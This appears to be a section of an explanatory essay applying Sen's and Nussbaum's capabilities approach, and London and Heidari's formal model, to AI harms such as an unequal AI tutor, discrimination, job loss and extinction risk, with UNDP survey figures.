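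Suppose a school gives three 14-year-olds the same AI maths tutor. Asha has her own room and speaks English, which the tutor handles well. Ravi shares a room with three noisy brothers and speaks Telugu, which the tutor often misunderstands. After a term, Asha has learned algebra and Ravi hasn't, although the school treated them equally if we count only software licences. Leela has all of Asha's advantages but spent the term playing cricket. She and Ravi get the same test score, but only Leela had a real chance to do better.

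Asha and Ravi differ in their conversion factors, which determine how much a person can get out of a resource. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) sorts these into personal, social and environmental factors. In its example, a bicycle is less useful to someone who never learned to ride, who lives where women may not cycle, or whose village has no decent roads. Ravi's crowded home is an environmental factor, but the tutor's poor Telugu is a fault in the product. *CARE* (2026), a framework for measuring how fairly AI tools serve people who need reproductive healthcare, adds "sociotechnical" conversion factors to cover such design problems. The school can open a quiet study room for Ravi, but it probably needs the developer to improve the tutor's Telugu.

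### Nussbaum's list

Sen has never fixed a list of the capabilities that matter most, but the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, has. Her list has ten items:

1. life
2. bodily health
3. bodily integrity
4. senses, imagination and thought
5. emotions
6. practical reason, which includes planning one's own life
7. affiliation, which includes being treated as an equal
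8. living with other species
9. play
10. control over one's political and material environment

Nussbaum argues that a society is not fully just, however rich it is, unless it guarantees everyone a minimum level of all ten central capabilities. She thinks each nation can work out the details for itself.

These thresholds work like rights. Each person has a claim to reach them, the government is mainly responsible for meeting that claim, and making other people better off doesn't excuse leaving someone below the line. The thresholds also apply to each capability separately, so a country can't make up for neglecting girls' schooling by building better hospitals. A sufficientarian who set a single income line would miss that failure if the girls' families had enough money.

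Nussbaum also rejects willingness to pay as a guide to what people are owed. Motorcyclists might pay a lot to ride without a helmet, while many people would pay little for their vote, but she counts only the vote as a basic entitlement. People may also learn to want less, forming what Nussbaum and Sen call adaptive preferences. For example, the girl would pay nothing to remove the stereotype that put her off engineering.

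Degrees of capability are more like welfare, because an analyst can compare gains in them and, with suitable weights, add them up. For example, a study room might help 30 pupils a little, while private lessons might help one pupil a lot. Nussbaum's theory does not go this far because it leaves open what justice requires once everyone has reached the minimum.

### A formal model

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, express these ideas in mathematics. They write a person's functionings as:

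*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*)

Here *x* is the person's resources, including any AI system they can get, *s* is the norms and infrastructure of their society, and *c* is their characteristics, such as eyesight and skills. The function *f* is how they choose to use what they have. Their freedom, *Q*, is the set of all combinations of functionings they could choose. Their real freedom, *Q\**, is the subset of those combinations that reach the minimum on every basic capability.

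The model sets two conditions for any action, by an AI system or another person, that changes someone's resources, characteristics or society:

1. It must not empty *Q\**. If the person could live above every minimum before, they must still be able to do so afterwards.
2. For each of the best lives open to the person, judged by their own values, it must leave open one that is at least as good.

London and Heidari also separate trivial benefits from meaningful ones. A smart speaker that saves someone from picking up a phone to play music usually provides a trivial benefit. An AI system that helps an older person with a failing memory plan meals and keep to a budget provides a meaningful one, because it preserves their independence. Such technology can do harm if it serves someone else's idea of a good life. If a daughter installs a monitoring system to keep her father safe, but he values privacy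 more than safety, London and Heidari would call this unjustified paternalism. They analyse coercion, deception, exploitation and domination in similar terms.

The model contains no data, so it can't show how often AI systems meet these conditions. The second condition is too strict if taken literally. Opening a better shop across the road from a shopkeeper would be impermissible if it took away the life the shopkeeper liked best. The automation in case C would be impermissible for the same reason, however much everyone else gained. Both conditions apply to one person at a time, which makes the model closer to a theory of rights than to a way of adding up welfare.

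### What UNDP measured

The best-known statistic based on the approach is the Human Development Index, which combines national figures for health, education and income. Sen helped design it for UNDP and describes its list of capabilities as very minimal. Because the index uses averages, the automation in case C would raise it by about 0.00002. UNDP also publishes an inequality-adjusted version, which would fall slightly.

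UNDP's 2025 Human Development Report, *A Matter of Choice*, looks at how AI could expand or reduce people's choices. It draws on a survey of 21 countries that represent 63% of the world's population, according to UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development*. About a fifth of respondents already used AI. Roughly two-thirds of respondents in countries with low, medium or high scores on the Human Development Index expected to use it for education, health or work within a year, compared with 46% in countries with very high scores.

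These figures measure use and expectations, not capabilities. Asha and Ravi would both say in a survey that they use an AI tutor. Two other findings in the UNDP report are more useful because they concern conversion factors. ChatGPT's answers were culturally closer to those of people in the most developed countries, and people with disabilities had unequal access to the internet.

UNDP argued in 2025 that AI could revive human development, but there is little sign of that so far. The Human Development Index rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with annual rises of about 0.005 before 2020, according to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026*.

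*A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) applies Nussbaum's version of the capabilities approach to AI and argues that judging people's lives only by their functionings is misleading. *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (2025) simulates homelessness policy and treats social and legal norms as conversion factors. Such a simulation can represent options that people have but don't take, which ordinary statistics rarely record.

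### Which capabilities do the four cases reduce?

Applied to the four cases, Nussbaum's list gives these results:

| Case | Capabilities reduced | For whom | Does anyone fall below a minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Discrimination | Affiliation, and control over one's material environment | 10,000 rejected applicants, and perhaps their whole group | Yes, because they can't seek work on equal terms |
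| B. Privacy loss | Perhaps control over one's environment | 50 million people | Probably not |
| C. Job loss | Control over one's material environment, and possibly health and life | 200,000 workers | It depends where society sets the minimum |
| D. Extinction risk | Life, and with it the other nine | Everyone alive | Yes, if the catastrophe happens |

The list supports Gheaus and Herzog's view that the workers in case C would need more than money, because it includes being able to work "as a human being" and to have relationships of mutual recognition with other workers. The list is less helpful for case B. It includes protection from unwarranted searches but doesn't mention privacy by name, so an analyst has to decide whether secret profiling is similar enough to an unwarranted search.

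Case D is difficult because it involves a risk, and London and Heidari's model has no probabilities. An analyst would have to add a rule about them. A rule against anything that might empty someone's *Q\** would forbid driving a car, while a rule against only what is certain to empty it would allow a developer to create the danger in case D.

### How far does the bridge reach?

Capabilities don't cover everything that rights protect. Sen imagines a woman, Natasha, who has decided to go out for the evening. If the authorities order her to go out, she does what she would have chosen anyway, but they have still violated her freedom. He also points out that women tend to live longer than men when both get equal care. Someone who cared only about giving both sexes an equal capability to live long might give men more medical attention, which would be unfair to women. Sen concludes that human rights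 and capabilities go well together as long as nobody tries to treat one as just a part of the other.

To measure welfare, the capabilities approach needs an agreed list of capabilities and a weight for each. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Morten Fibieger Byskov has identified at least 14 methods of selecting capabilities. Even people who agree on a list may weight its items differently and so disagree about which harm is worse. Suppose each rejected applicant in case A loses 4 points of equal respect and 2 points of meaningful work, while each displaced worker in case C loses 1 point of respect and 4 of work. With equal weights, the applicant loses more, by 6 points to 5. If work counts double, the worker loses more, by 9 to 8. If the analyst adds up everyone's losses, job loss is far worse with either set of weights, because it affects 20 times as many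 people.

Thresholds don't remove the need to choose between people. Suppose an education ministry can afford to bring either 1,000 deaf pupils or 20,000 speakers of minority languages up to the minimum, and the deaf pupils are much further below it. Nussbaum would call neglecting either group a failure of justice. She accepts that governments may have to set temporary priorities, but she gives no formula for doing so. And if the workers in case C still had enough of every capability, someone would have to weigh their large losses against 100 million small gains. Limited aggregation is one way to do that, but the capabilities approach neither requires it nor rules it out.

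Data are another problem, because what people do is almost always easier to observe than what they could have done. A school can look up Ravi's and Leela's test scores, but it would have to visit their homes to find out why the scores are the same. Better technology helps only partly. Slides for UNDP's *A matter of choice* describe using AI and satellite data to estimate the Human Development Index for 61,591 municipalities. Such estimates could show where people are poor or badly educated, but they could not show who lacks a quiet room.

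The approach also offers little guidance about people who may never exist. Like the Maastricht Principles, it can protect people in 2180 only if people are alive then.

### Who should set the weights?

Sen thinks the public should choose the capabilities and their weights through open discussion, and he sees having to do this as an advantage. An analyst who uses market prices also relies on weights, but nobody has had to defend them. Sen expects the right weights to change with circumstances. Food should come first when people are starving, but shelter may matter more once they are well fed. The list of capabilities can also change. Internet access was irrelevant when India became independent in 1947 but had become important by 2005.

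Nussbaum objects that some matters are too important to leave to local tradition. Many societies have considered it just to give women fewer rights than men. Sen can reply that he wants discussion to cross borders so that outsiders can challenge such prejudices. But Jansson argues in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'* (2016) that even a procedure like Sen's can't avoid assumptions about what is valuable.

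Public reasoning can rule out some weights. A minister could hardly defend giving Ravi's education no weight because he speaks Telugu. But it may leave several reasonable rankings. In the example with points, the rejected applicants could reasonably argue for equal weights, and the displaced workers for counting work double. Sen has not explained in detail how the public should choose between these rankings. If people simply vote, the 100 million winners in case C can outvote the 200,000 workers.

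Sen therefore leaves the ranking to public discussion. This is reasonable when a government is choosing between study rooms and clinics, since voters can see the results and change their minds. It works less well for case D, because future people can't join the discussion and nobody could correct the decision after an extinction.
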